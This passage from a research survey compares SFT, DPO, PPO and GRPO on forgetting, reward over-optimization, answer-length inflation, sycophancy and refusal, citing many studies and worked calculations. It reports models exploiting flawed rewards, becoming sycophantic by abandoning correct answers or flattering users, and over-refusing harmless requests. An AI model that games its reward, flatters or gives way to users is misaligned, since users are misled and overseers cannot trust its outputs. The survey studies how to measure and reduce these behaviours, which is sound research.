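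Most of the damage was to answers the model had to write out. At the highest learning rate, scores on programming, mathematics, instruction following and safety fell by 20 to 49 points on average, while scores on tests with fixed answer options fell by 3 to 8. Some of the drop may reflect a lost ability to produce usable answers rather than lost knowledge, as with the failed multiple-choice exams in the previous section.

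Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign of forgetting that wouldn't require testing old skills. Neither the size of the weight changes nor the loss on the new task distinguished runs with severe forgetting from the rest. They didn't try KL divergence.

### Where drift fails as a predictor

Other work from 2026 has mostly also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than ordinary SFT. *GFT* (2026) found that SFT on mathematics moved a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model furthest from its starting point and lowered its scores on other tests, while GRPO largely preserved them. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared several reasoning models before and after RL training by other developers and found almost no loss in instruction following.

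The choice of teacher also affects forgetting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma 3 12B than in Qwen3 14B, whose responses were presumably more like the teacher's. The Qwen3 SFT model even beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a science test.

Evidence for drift as a predictor is mixed:

- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one dataset. On another, of biomedical questions, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation rests on only six runs.
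- *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared GRPO with a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves towards the ones that score well. For that method, old skills declined as KL grew. For GRPO there was no such relationship, possibly because its KL penalty kept drift within a safe range.
- In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), an SFT model kept 83% of its earlier performance and a model trained by on-policy distillation kept 95%, although both had drifted by the same amount. The paper measured drift by a different distance between sets of responses, so this isn't a direct test of KL.

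Even if drift predicts forgetting, larger models may forget less at the same drift. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models of several sizes on grade-school mathematics and found that safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL grew, but less in the larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues saw no such benefit from size for SFT on chemistry, where models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all reached high accuracy only by losing old skills.

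A more direct measure would be the change in the model's outputs on old data, which is how *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting. It found that a KL penalty computed on a sample of pretraining text greatly reduced forgetting.

Few of these experiments involved DPO. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models with DPO on one set of preferences and then another. Depending on the objectives and their order, the second round weakened the first set of preferences, left them unchanged or strengthened them. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) found that the loss of abilities under DPO doesn't rise or fall steadily as β changes, and that some losses persisted. Testing only one or two values of β can therefore mislead about how much a model forgets under DPO. The best matched comparison with PPO is still the five-dataset study from 2024, in which, on average, DPO lowered the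 starting model's coding score and PPO raised it.

### Forgetting on the training task itself

An average score can rise while a model loses the ability to solve some problems. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* therefore tracks each problem separately. Its *attained gain* is the rise from the starting success rate to the best rate at any checkpoint so far, and its *unrecovered loss* is the fall from that best rate to the current one. Averaged over problems,

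net gain = attained gain − unrecovered loss

On competition mathematics, a Qwen3 8B model trained with a form of GRPO had an attained gain of 28.2 points and an unrecovered loss of 17.5, for a net gain of 10.7. Mixing in correct answers from earlier in the run lowered the attained gain to 22.1 and the unrecovered loss to 4.5, which raised the net gain to 17.6.

On-policy sampling contributes to this problem because a model that stops producing correct answers to a question has no successes left to learn from. To separate this effect from other features of RL, the paper collected correct answers from GRPO runs and trained new models on them with SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order caused more unrecovered loss than the shuffled order in all six settings, and usually a lower final score. Tang and colleagues, however, found that shuffling online pairs made contrastive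 training worse. Keeping the data close to the current policy may therefore help a model learn from each comparison but also make it forget earlier answers.

### Over-optimization with and without a reward model

Retaining old skills doesn't mean that the model is improving at what people want, because a reward model is only an estimate of people's preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when the two come apart. They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained a second on its labels, and optimized against the second. For reinforcement learning, a simple formula described the true score:

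R = d · ( a − b · log d ), with d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the reward model's size and data. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the true score peaks at a KL of about 20 and falls back to its starting value at a KL of about 148. The learned reward can keep rising throughout.

PPO can exploit a reward model in two ways. Its samples may differ so much from the preference data that the reward model scores them unreliably, rating some too high. Or the reward model may have learned a false rule from the preference data, such as that confident answers are better. A KL penalty slows PPO's shift toward overrated responses but doesn't correct their scores.

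Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO can over-optimize even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar method whose loss falls to zero at a fixed margin. They tried seven values of β for each, and GPT-4's ratings of the summaries rose and then fell as KL increased. When β allowed a lot of drift, the model was often at its best after a quarter of an epoch.

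The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately. IPO was the least affected, probably because its loss has a fixed target. The formula for reward models also fitted the DPO-type methods well, but a plain quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the good fit is weak evidence about the cause.

The causes are probably different. DPO's loss does little to control the probability of responses outside the dataset, as the far policy in the three-response example showed. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data. PPO would sample such responses and score them with the reward model, which helps if the bad ones get low scores and does harm if they get high ones.

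This affects how developers can detect the problem. Under PPO, a growing gap between the reward model's scores and an independent judge's ratings is a warning. Under DPO, the training statistics gave almost no warning. For models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the policy ranked correctly showed which model wrote better summaries, so the only reliable check was to sample responses and judge them. In Tang and colleagues' curves of quality against KL, sampling online raised the peak but did not prevent the later decline.

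*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) studies a model that adjusts sound settings and has to answer in a fixed format. With a low β, offline DPO often broke the format on unfamiliar requests, while online GRPO stayed within it. But GRPO received a reward of −1 for every answer in the wrong format, so its advantage came from that penalty as well as from fresh samples.

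### Longer answers

Length is the best-studied form of over-optimization, partly because it is easy to measure. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on HH-RLHF and on summaries of forum posts. The preferred responses in HH-RLHF were about 5% longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7, but DPO made the model's answers about twice as long.

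Length explained little of the variation in DPO's implied reward on responses in the dataset, but 30% to 46% of it on responses that the trained policy wrote. On HH-RLHF, answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch, and the win rate peaked at the same point. Park and colleagues suspect that the policy learned length first because it was an easy feature and never learned the harder ones, and that the GPT-4 judge's bias toward long answers contributed to the early peak.

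Their remedy subtracts α times the number of tokens from the reward. After the same derivation as for DPO, the margin becomes

β log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − β log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) + α · ( |y_c| − |y_r| )

where |y| is a response's length. Take α = 0.01 and a chosen response that is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one. The margin starts at 0.2 instead of zero, which lowers the pair's weight in the first update from 0.50 to 0.45. If the chosen response is 20 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.55. The policy therefore learns less from preferences that length could explain. On HH-RLHF, the model trained this way ended with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, in answers about half as long and with less than 40% of the KL. A later variant, in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), shortened DPO's answers by 10% to 40%.

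Controlling length didn't stop over-optimization, though. When Rafailov and colleagues added Park's length term, quality still fell at high KL. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this is a general problem, since correcting one bias in a reward can push training towards another. It also points out that length still affects length-corrected scores. One model's corrected AlpacaEval win rate varied between 23% and 29% when it was told to write longer or shorter answers.

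Online training against a reward model still inflates answer length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3 8B's answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Rescaling the reward to account for length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8. This suggests that most of the extra length was unnecessary and that the reward caused it, rather than online sampling itself.

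The loss can also affect response length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model for images and text with RLVR. GRPO made the responses longer, while GSPO, a related method that calculates probability ratios for whole responses, made them shorter. Both methods are online, so the apparent effect of online training on length could depend on which one is compared with DPO.

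### Small drift towards the wrong answer

Return to the model that gives correct answers 40% of the time, and suppose that it also has a favourite wrong answer, which flatters the user and has a probability of 0.4. A faulty reward pays only for that answer. The nearest policy that always earns the reward gives it every time, at a KL of

log( 1 / 0.4 ) ≈ 0.92

This is exactly the KL of the nearest policy that is always correct. The two training runs produce the same drift, but one raises accuracy from 40% to 100% and the other lowers it to zero. The model might score equally well on tests of its other skills after either run.

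A bias towards nearby solutions can make a bad habit easier to reinforce, because the more often the starting model shows the habit, the less it has to drift to show it all the time. This is one reason why a reward model that favours sycophancy can amplify it so easily. Even a small error in the reward can have a large effect. If two responses are equally likely under the starting model and the reward model overrates one by 0.2, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives that response 88% of the time, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.33.

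Average drift can also hide a large change on a few prompts. If training changes only a model's answers to questions about medicine doses, and these make up 1% of the test prompts, a KL of 3 on those questions adds 0.03 to the average. If the test prompts include no such questions, the change doesn't affect the average. To find changes like this, a developer has to measure drift separately for each kind of prompt and then check the answers.

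## Measuring changes in sycophancy

Sycophancy appears only when a user states a belief, objects to an answer or hopes for praise, and it takes several forms. One model may drop a correct answer as soon as the user objects, while another keeps its correct answers but praises every poem it is given. Two studies that measure different forms can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be correct.

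In 2026, two teams examined the same open models and seemed to disagree about whether preference training makes them sycophantic. Neither compared online with offline training on the same preference pairs. The closest thing to such a comparison is one person's series of experiments on a single 8-billion-parameter model.

### A rise at the DPO stage

Blank and colleagues measured how readily a model gives up a correct answer. The model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, the user objects without proposing another answer, and the model answers again. A switch to a wrong option counts as sycophantic. The study used 1,000 questions that all 49 models had answered correctly. The score is an average over 11 objections, which range from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research has proved the answer wrong.

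By this measure, OLMo 3 7B changed its answer after an objection 12% of the time after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after the final RLVR stage. The rate varied widely between objections, and after DPO one of them changed the model's answer 92% of the time while another never did.

OLMo's DPO dataset has about 260,000 pairs. In almost half of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 are longer conversations. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model separately on each of the two large parts. Its sycophancy rate rose to 21% with the GPT-judged pairs and to 35% with the Qwen pairs, according to the paper's main text, though the detailed results give 38% for the Qwen pairs.

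They then swapped the labels on the Qwen pairs, so that the small model's responses became the chosen ones. The rate fell to 0.6%, about 12 points below the SFT model's, so exposure to the text alone can't explain the rise. But training on the swapped labels also lowered accuracy on MMLU from 56% to 39%, partly because the trained model copied the small model's wordy style and ran out of space before answering.

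### Learning from the difference between two models

The Qwen pairs follow an approach called *delta learning*, which assumes that a student can learn from the difference in quality between two models. A developer can therefore label the stronger model's response as chosen without judging any individual pair. This saves effort, but the label then reflects every difference between the two models, including traits that nobody wanted to teach.

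Suppose that teacher C writes every chosen response and teacher R every rejected one. Given two responses y₁ and y₂, the probability that y₁ is the chosen one is

σ( log( p_C(y₁) / p_R(y₁) ) − log( p_C(y₂) / p_R(y₂) ) )

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the teachers give to a response. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log( p_C / p_R ) as the reward. DPO therefore rewards whatever C does more often than R, even if C does it rarely.

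Blank and colleagues apply the log-ratio to the teachers' rates of giving way. Qwen3-32B gives way 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%, a ratio of 22.5 and a log-ratio of 3.1. With the 32B model's responses as the chosen ones, the student gave way far more often than either teacher. OLMo 2 7B gives way much more often than Qwen3-32B, at 46%, but OLMo 2 32B, the model it was paired with, gives way 27% of the time. The log-ratio for that pair is only 0.5, and the student gave way just 18% of the time.

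Across 15 students, each trained on a different pair of teachers, the log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76). The fit is strong, but the pairs reuse the same nine teachers, so the students aren't 15 independent tests.

The teachers' size might explain much of the same pattern. Qwen3-14B gives way slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, at 5.3% against 6.7%, so choosing its responses over the smaller model's should have made the student less sycophantic. Instead, the student's rate rose to 24.5%, and with the labels swapped it fell to 6.6%. In the OLMo 2 pairs, by contrast, the smaller teacher is the more sycophantic one, and choosing its responses raised the student's rate. Counting the original Qwen pair, size and the log-ratio each correctly predict whether the student's rate rises or falls in 14 of the 16 pairs of single teachers.

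The derivation also doesn't explain why the student would apply something it learned on ordinary prompts to conversations in which a user objects to an answer. Those conversations are very different, and almost none of the training pairs contain such an objection.

The choice of teachers also mattered for Tülu 3 8B. Its official DPO stage, which used GPT-judged pairs, lowered its sycophancy rate from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu's prompts but had the two Qwen models write the responses, DPO raised the rate to 27%. The training settings may also have differed, because the team used OLMo's. Still, the two DPO runs started from the same SFT model and ended 20 points apart, so readers should be cautious about attributing either result to DPO itself.

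### Other losses and failed filters

Blank and colleagues also trained OLMo's SFT model on the full DPO dataset with six other contrastive losses and with SFT on the chosen responses alone. The second column gives the share of replies in which the grading program could not find an answer.

| Training | Gives way | Unreadable replies |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| DPO (official model) | 31.6% | 6.1% |
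| APO-Zero | 32.4% | 10.7% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 13.9% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 7.4% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 27.2% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | 0.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% | 48.9% |

All six match or exceed DPO, while SFT on the chosen responses produces a little under half of DPO's rise. The rejected responses therefore seem to matter, which is consistent with the log-ratio account. The ranking among the contrastive losses is less reliable because nearly half of the APO-Down model's replies were unreadable and ORPO used a learning rate eight times DPO's. It is also unclear which IPO the team ran, because the paper cites a different method with the same initials. All of these losses were applied offline to other models' responses, so the table does not measure the effect of fresh samples.

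The rise in sycophancy does not seem to come from a few bad examples that could be removed. The team found only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and in those the chosen response was a better answer to a reasonable request. An AI judge then rated every pair for agreement with the user. When just one of the two responses endorsed a user's false belief, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time, so if anything the labels favored correcting people.

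Blank and colleagues next tried a filter based on the model's internal activations. They used the average difference between the SFT and DPO models' activations on the test questions to represent the new behaviour, then removed the pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed in the way most similar to it. Removing 60,000 pairs had little effect, although in earlier work by another team, removing 30,000 this way had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour.

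They also tried to find the most sycophantic pairs by looking for chosen responses that became more likely when a system prompt told the model to yield to social pressure. Training on the top 25,000 of these pairs raised sycophancy less than 3 points more than training on 25,000 random pairs did, and with OLMo's usual settings there was no difference.

Training on random subsets of the Qwen pairs suggests why filtering failed. The student gave way 14% of the time after training on 10,000 pairs, 27% after 50,000 and 31% after 75,000, which is about the rate of the official DPO model. Each pair seems to contribute a little, so a filter that removes 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs leaves more than enough to produce the effect. Instead of filtering, Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, which in practice could mean having a judge pick from many models.

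### Was the sycophancy already there?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reach a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They tested OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B after each stage of training, using three benchmarks:

- **SycEval** challenges the model's answers to mathematics and medical questions, and counts how often a correct answer becomes a wrong one.
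- **The Perez test** has a user describe their background and views before asking for the model's opinion. A score of 50% is neutral.
- **ELEPHANT** measures social sycophancy, such as validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct advice or accepting a doubtful premise.

In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points.

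Both studies include OLMo and Tülu, so the results can be shown side by side. The first two rows for each model come from Blank and colleagues, who also tried six objections that name a specific wrong answer. The other rows come from Yang and colleagues. All figures are percentages, and "final" means after RLVR.

| Model | Test | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 3 7B** | Objection, no answer named | – | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
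| | Objection, wrong answer named | – | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| | SycEval | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Perez | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | ELEPHANT | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| **Tülu 3 8B** | Objection, no answer named | – | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| | Objection, wrong answer named | – | 71.4 | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| | SycEval | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| | Perez | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| | ELEPHANT | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

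The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Three of the four increases in sycophancy score that Yang and colleagues found were in OLMo at the DPO stage, one on each of their three benchmarks. Both teams found that Tülu became less sycophantic on tests where the user disputes a factual answer. They disagree mostly about the size of the change in OLMo.

**Measures.** SycEval's challenges always name a wrong answer, sometimes with an invented citation to support it. When Blank and colleagues named one, OLMo's SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, so DPO had almost no room to raise that rate. OLMo's rise at the DPO stage disappears in this test, which affects their main conclusion, although they argue that naming an answer doesn't affect their conclusions because the ranking of the models stays mostly the same.

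The effect of the Qwen pairs also disappears in Tülu when the user names an answer, even though Tülu's rates are well below 100%, so a ceiling can't be the whole explanation. When the user objected without naming an answer, the Tülu model trained on Qwen responses gave way 27% of the time and the official DPO model 7%. When the user named one, the rates were 60% and 61%. The teachers show the same pattern. Qwen3-0.6B almost never changes its answer when the user simply objects, but it does so 59% of the time when the user names an alternative, slightly more often than Qwen3-32B at 54%. The small model may therefore be less able to act on a vague objection, rather than more willing to stand up to the user. If so, the students partly learned to revise an answer on request.

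Dividing the SFT score by a later score makes the change look small when both are high. On the Perez test, OLMo's SFT score is 85% of its final score. Measured from the neutral point of 50%, however, the SFT model has only 68% of the final model's bias. Most of the increase after SFT came during RLVR, which added 11.7 points, compared with 2.2 from DPO. An online stage can therefore raise a sycophancy score more than DPO does, though RLVR added only 1.5 points for Tülu.

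The overall ELEPHANT score also leaves out some large changes, including two on its dataset of forum posts by people whom the community judged to be in the wrong. On these posts, DPO made OLMo avoid direct advice 18 points more often but accept the poster's framing 17 points less often.

SycEval also measures whether a model accepts correction when its first answer was wrong. Blank and colleagues' main test can't measure this because every first answer is right, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. On SycEval, DPO made OLMo more likely to abandon a right answer (60.5% to 63.8%) and less likely to abandon a wrong one (76.4% to 71.2%). It had the opposite effect on both rates for Tülu.

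Unlike Tülu's, OLMo's preference data included the Qwen pairs. Yang and colleagues evaluated the released models without retraining them on other data, so their results can't show what effect different preference pairs would have had.

They scored the training data by finding a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measuring how strongly each example points toward agreement. SFT and preference examples had similar average scores, but OLMo saw 17 times as many SFT examples, and for each model the four highest-scoring datasets were all SFT data. This is weak evidence about the cause, partly because the top dataset for OLMo consists of mathematics word problems about people such as a sceptical farmer, which aren't obviously sycophantic. DPO also learns from the difference between chosen and rejected responses, which an overall average doesn't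 capture. Chosen responses scored higher on average than rejected ones in all three model families.

SFT data can also pass on the effects of earlier preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models, which had already gone through preference training, generated much of this data.

### When a reward amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which optimizing a reward makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, and let p be the share of the reference model's responses that agree with it. As in the derivation of DPO, the optimal policy reweights each response by exp( r / β ). Let M_agree be the average of exp( r / β ) over the reference model's agreeing responses, and M_correct the average over those that don't agree. The new share of agreeing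 responses is

p · M_agree / ( p · M_agree + (1 − p) · M_correct )

so sycophancy rises exactly when M_agree is greater than M_correct.

Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing response has a reward of 0.2, and every correction has a reward of 0. With β = 0.1, M_agree is e², or about 7.4, and M_correct is 1. The share of agreeing responses rises from 20% to 65%. If the reference model agreed 0.1% of the time instead, the same rewards would raise the share to 0.7%.

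The condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards when β is large, but rare high-reward responses can reverse the result when β is small. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing responses have a reward of −0.2 and the tenth has 0.5, while corrections still get 0. Agreement now has the lower average reward, at −0.13. With β = 1, agreement's share of responses falls slightly, from 20% to 18%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 79%, because the policy concentrates on the few agreeing responses with high rewards. Two runs with the same reward can therefore change sycophancy in opposite directions if their KL penalties differ.

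Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. The gap depends on the average log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response, which can be negative even when they prefer it most of the time. For example, if annotators prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they prefer it 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative.

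One experiment measured how common the gap is by having public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic than its SFT version, but the experiments didn't include DPO.

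This theory describes the optimum that PPO and DPO share, so it gives no reason to expect them to differ. Its remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest sufficient penalty is β · log( M_agree / M_correct ), which is exactly 0.2 in the first example. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty in training, and applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

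A preference for agreement among annotators can't easily explain OLMo's rise in sycophancy, because its labels favoured correcting false beliefs. But those labels barely cover conversations in which a user objects to a correct answer. The reward that DPO learned could still favour giving way in those conversations, as a side effect of other differences between the two Qwen models.

### Four methods on the same pairs

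The closest matched test is a series of blog posts by the GitHub user JNK234 on which method best *removes* sycophancy. In *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, the author first used SFT to teach Qwen3-8B to flatter users and accept their mistakes. For example, the model congratulated a user who wrongly guessed that the pharynx connects the mouth to the stomach. The author then made 3,074 pairs, each with an honest chosen response and a sycophantic rejected one, and trained this model on them with DPO.

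*DPO Hides Sycophancy. SimPO Reorganizes It* and *Deeper Alignment Made a Worse Model* repeat the experiment with SimPO and IPO. *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace* adds GRPO, an online method that here uses a reward model trained on the same 3,074 pairs. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged more than 20,000 responses from each version. The figures are percentages, and lower is better in every row except the last.

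| | Original | Sycophantic SFT | DPO | SimPO | IPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a suggested wrong answer | 39.3 | 60.4 | 44.7 | 27.5 | 41.7 | 31.1 |
| Abandons a correct answer | 25.9 | 60.0 | 26.4 | 10.4 | 25.7 | 8.2 |
| Flatters the user's work | 11.5 | 19.6 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 17.0 | 11.3 |
| Overall sycophancy, as reported | 25.6 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 17.6 | 28.1 | 16.9 |
| Correct answers without pressure | 61.6 | 48.5 | 57.7 | 55.8 | 46.6 | 53.1 |

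Sycophancy was 10 points lower with GRPO than with DPO, but this difference is hard to attribute to fresh samples because SimPO, which is offline, did about as well as GRPO.

SimPO may even have done better than GRPO. Every other model's overall score is the plain average of the three rates above it, but SimPO's three rates average 14.6%, not the reported 17.6%. Unless SimPO's score was calculated differently, one of its figures is wrong. If the mistake is in the overall score, SimPO beats GRPO.

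The methods also had different side effects. The GRPO model was the best at defending correct answers, but it flattered poems and weak arguments more than the DPO model did. It hedged in 18% of its factual answers, more than any other version, and hedging can avoid sycophancy without helping the user much. IPO lowered factual accuracy by 15 points from the original model. Its gap between log-ratios reached 35, although the loss sets a target of 5, so training had changed the model much more than intended.

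The choice of settings could explain many of these differences. The author tried several configurations of SimPO, IPO and GRPO but describes only one for DPO, and reports no repeat runs with different seeds. A GRPO run that reduced the reward to +1 or −1 scored 31.2% overall, worse than any of the offline methods. In about half of its groups, all eight responses had the same reward, so those groups provided no training signal. The gap between the two GRPO runs is larger than the gap between GRPO and DPO.

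The choice of test mattered here too. A quick check used during training reads the probability of a single answer token. On this check, GRPO seemed to have barely worked, because a user's wrong suggestion still appeared to raise the rate of wrong answers by about 26 points. When the finished model wrote out its answers, the increase was only 2.7 points.

The series also claims that DPO hides sycophancy while SimPO removes its internal trace. The evidence comes from a simple classifier trained to predict sycophantic answers from the SFT model's activations, then applied to the other models. Its scores on the SimPO model were 0.503 in the second post, 0.429 in the third and 0.676 in the fourth, where 0.5 is chance, so the claim isn't secure. In a separate test, the DPO model relearned sycophancy in five training steps, while the original model needed more than 50. But the original model had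 never learned sycophancy before, and the test didn't cover the other methods.

This single-author study used one model, deliberately made sycophantic, and preference pairs that target sycophancy directly. It shows that methods can differ a good deal on the same pairs, but doesn't establish that online training causes the difference. Ordinary preference data is also much less explicit, and the worry with such data is that training will add unintended sycophancy.

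### An online run on OLMo's pairs

None of these studies trains a reward model on OLMo's Qwen pairs and uses it for online training. An experimenter could start from OLMo's SFT model and compare offline DPO on the recorded pairs with online DPO on fresh pairs that the reward model labels. A GRPO run with the same reward model would test the effect of the loss. OLMo's RLVR stage can't replace these comparisons, because its rewards don't come from those pairs and it starts from a model that has already been through DPO.

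The result is hard to predict. If the reward model learned the full log-ratio between the two Qwen models, online training could raise sycophancy as much as DPO did. But a 0.6-billion-parameter model's text is usually easy to tell from a 32-billion-parameter model's, so the reward model might rely on a few obvious signs of quality and never learn the trait that makes the student back down.

The experimenter could answer part of the question without training a policy, by collecting the SFT model's replies to objections, with and without a named answer, and checking whether the reward model gives higher scores to the replies that back down. By Shapira and colleagues' condition, that would show whether optimizing this reward should make OLMo more sycophantic. Repeating the check with the reward implied by Blank and colleagues' DPO model would show whether the two methods had learned different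 rewards from the same pairs.

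## Measuring changes in refusal and persona

Researchers measure two kinds of refusal error: *harmful compliance*, the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with, and *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that it refuses. XSTest, a common benchmark, covers both with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words (for example, "How to kill a Python program?").

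Either number can be misleading on its own. A model that refused everything would never comply with a harmful request, so *DOG-DPO* (2026), a method for selecting safety data, also tests models on XSTest's safe prompts. A broken model that writes gibberish also scores well on harmful requests, because it gives no usable help.

The number of answers sampled per request also matters, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. *MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, 2025) sampled ten answers to each of a set of disguised attacks on software agents. One version of Llama 3.1 8B refused in 97% of its answers but refused all ten times for only 79.8% of the attacks.

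### Safety training on the same comparisons

The matched evidence on refusal comes from the two 2024 studies that compared PPO with DPO. Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 expert comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They merged the labels by marking the more helpful response as chosen if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise.

The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B. Evaluation models released with the dataset scored the responses. These models were not used in training. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model from the same release. Each indented row adds a change to the row above it.

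| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| – with SFT on safe responses first | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| – without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| – without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
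| PPO from the general SFT model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| – with SFT on safe responses first | 99.6% | 4.47 |

From the same SFT model, PPO's rate of safe responses was 44 percentage points higher than DPO's. But a better starting model and cleaner preference pairs raised DPO's rate by 40 points without any online training. The cleaning removed pairs in which both responses were safe. Under the merging rule, these are the only pairs decided by helpfulness, so the remaining data had no training signal for it.

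Iterative DPO gives some idea of what fresh samples add. After SFT on safe responses, DPO on the recorded pairs reached 71.8%. When that SFT model generated new responses and a reward model labelled them, one round of DPO reached 86.7% and a second reached 99.7%. The labels also changed, so the gain may not come from the fresh samples alone.

By the fourth round, the model trained with iterative DPO was as safe as the PPO model but much less helpful. It may have been refusing harmless requests, or its answers may have been poor in some other way. Helpfulness scores can't distinguish between these explanations, and the comparison includes no dedicated test of over-refusal.

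Ivison and colleagues covered more kinds of data. Their safety score averages XSTest with ToxiGen, a test of hateful text, and their truthfulness score comes from TruthfulQA. The SFT model scored 91.8 for safety and 56.6 for truthfulness. Each cell gives DPO's score first and PPO's second:

| Preference data | Safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 / 92.6 | 56.2 / 54.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 67.3 / 79.4 | 58.5 / 55.8 |
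| HH-RLHF | 93.4 / 92.8 | 60.0 / 58.0 |
| Nectar | 93.3 / 92.6 | 68.1 / 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 / 91.8 | 69.3 / 71.5 |

PPO averages 2.3 points above DPO in safety, but the lead comes entirely from Chatbot Arena. On the other four datasets, PPO averages 0.2 points below DPO. In truthfulness, it averages 2.5 points below DPO, and Nectar accounts for most of that gap.

Both methods made the model less safe on Chatbot Arena, where volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic responses, but PPO reduced safety about half as much as DPO. On Nectar, PPO raised truthfulness by 3.5 points and DPO by 11.5. PPO raised truthfulness more than DPO on UltraFeedback, however, which suggests that it does not always learn less from its data. With only one run per cell, the safest interpretation is that the two methods differ in safety only when the preferences themselves are harmful.

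*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), which used three seeds per setting, confirms that training on Chatbot Arena data can weaken refusal. DPO on these preferences lowered refusal of harmful prompts by 9.1 points in one model and by 6.8 points in a matched model that had been trained on safety-related text late in pretraining. The damage from the same loss and the same preference pairs therefore also depends on the model's pretraining data.

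### Fewer refusals from pairs that favour refusal

Refusal can weaken even when every label is meant to strengthen it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tried to increase refusal in two models that already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two responses to each of a set of unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, and a judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the preferred response. If both were refusals or neither was, a general reward model chose the preferred one.

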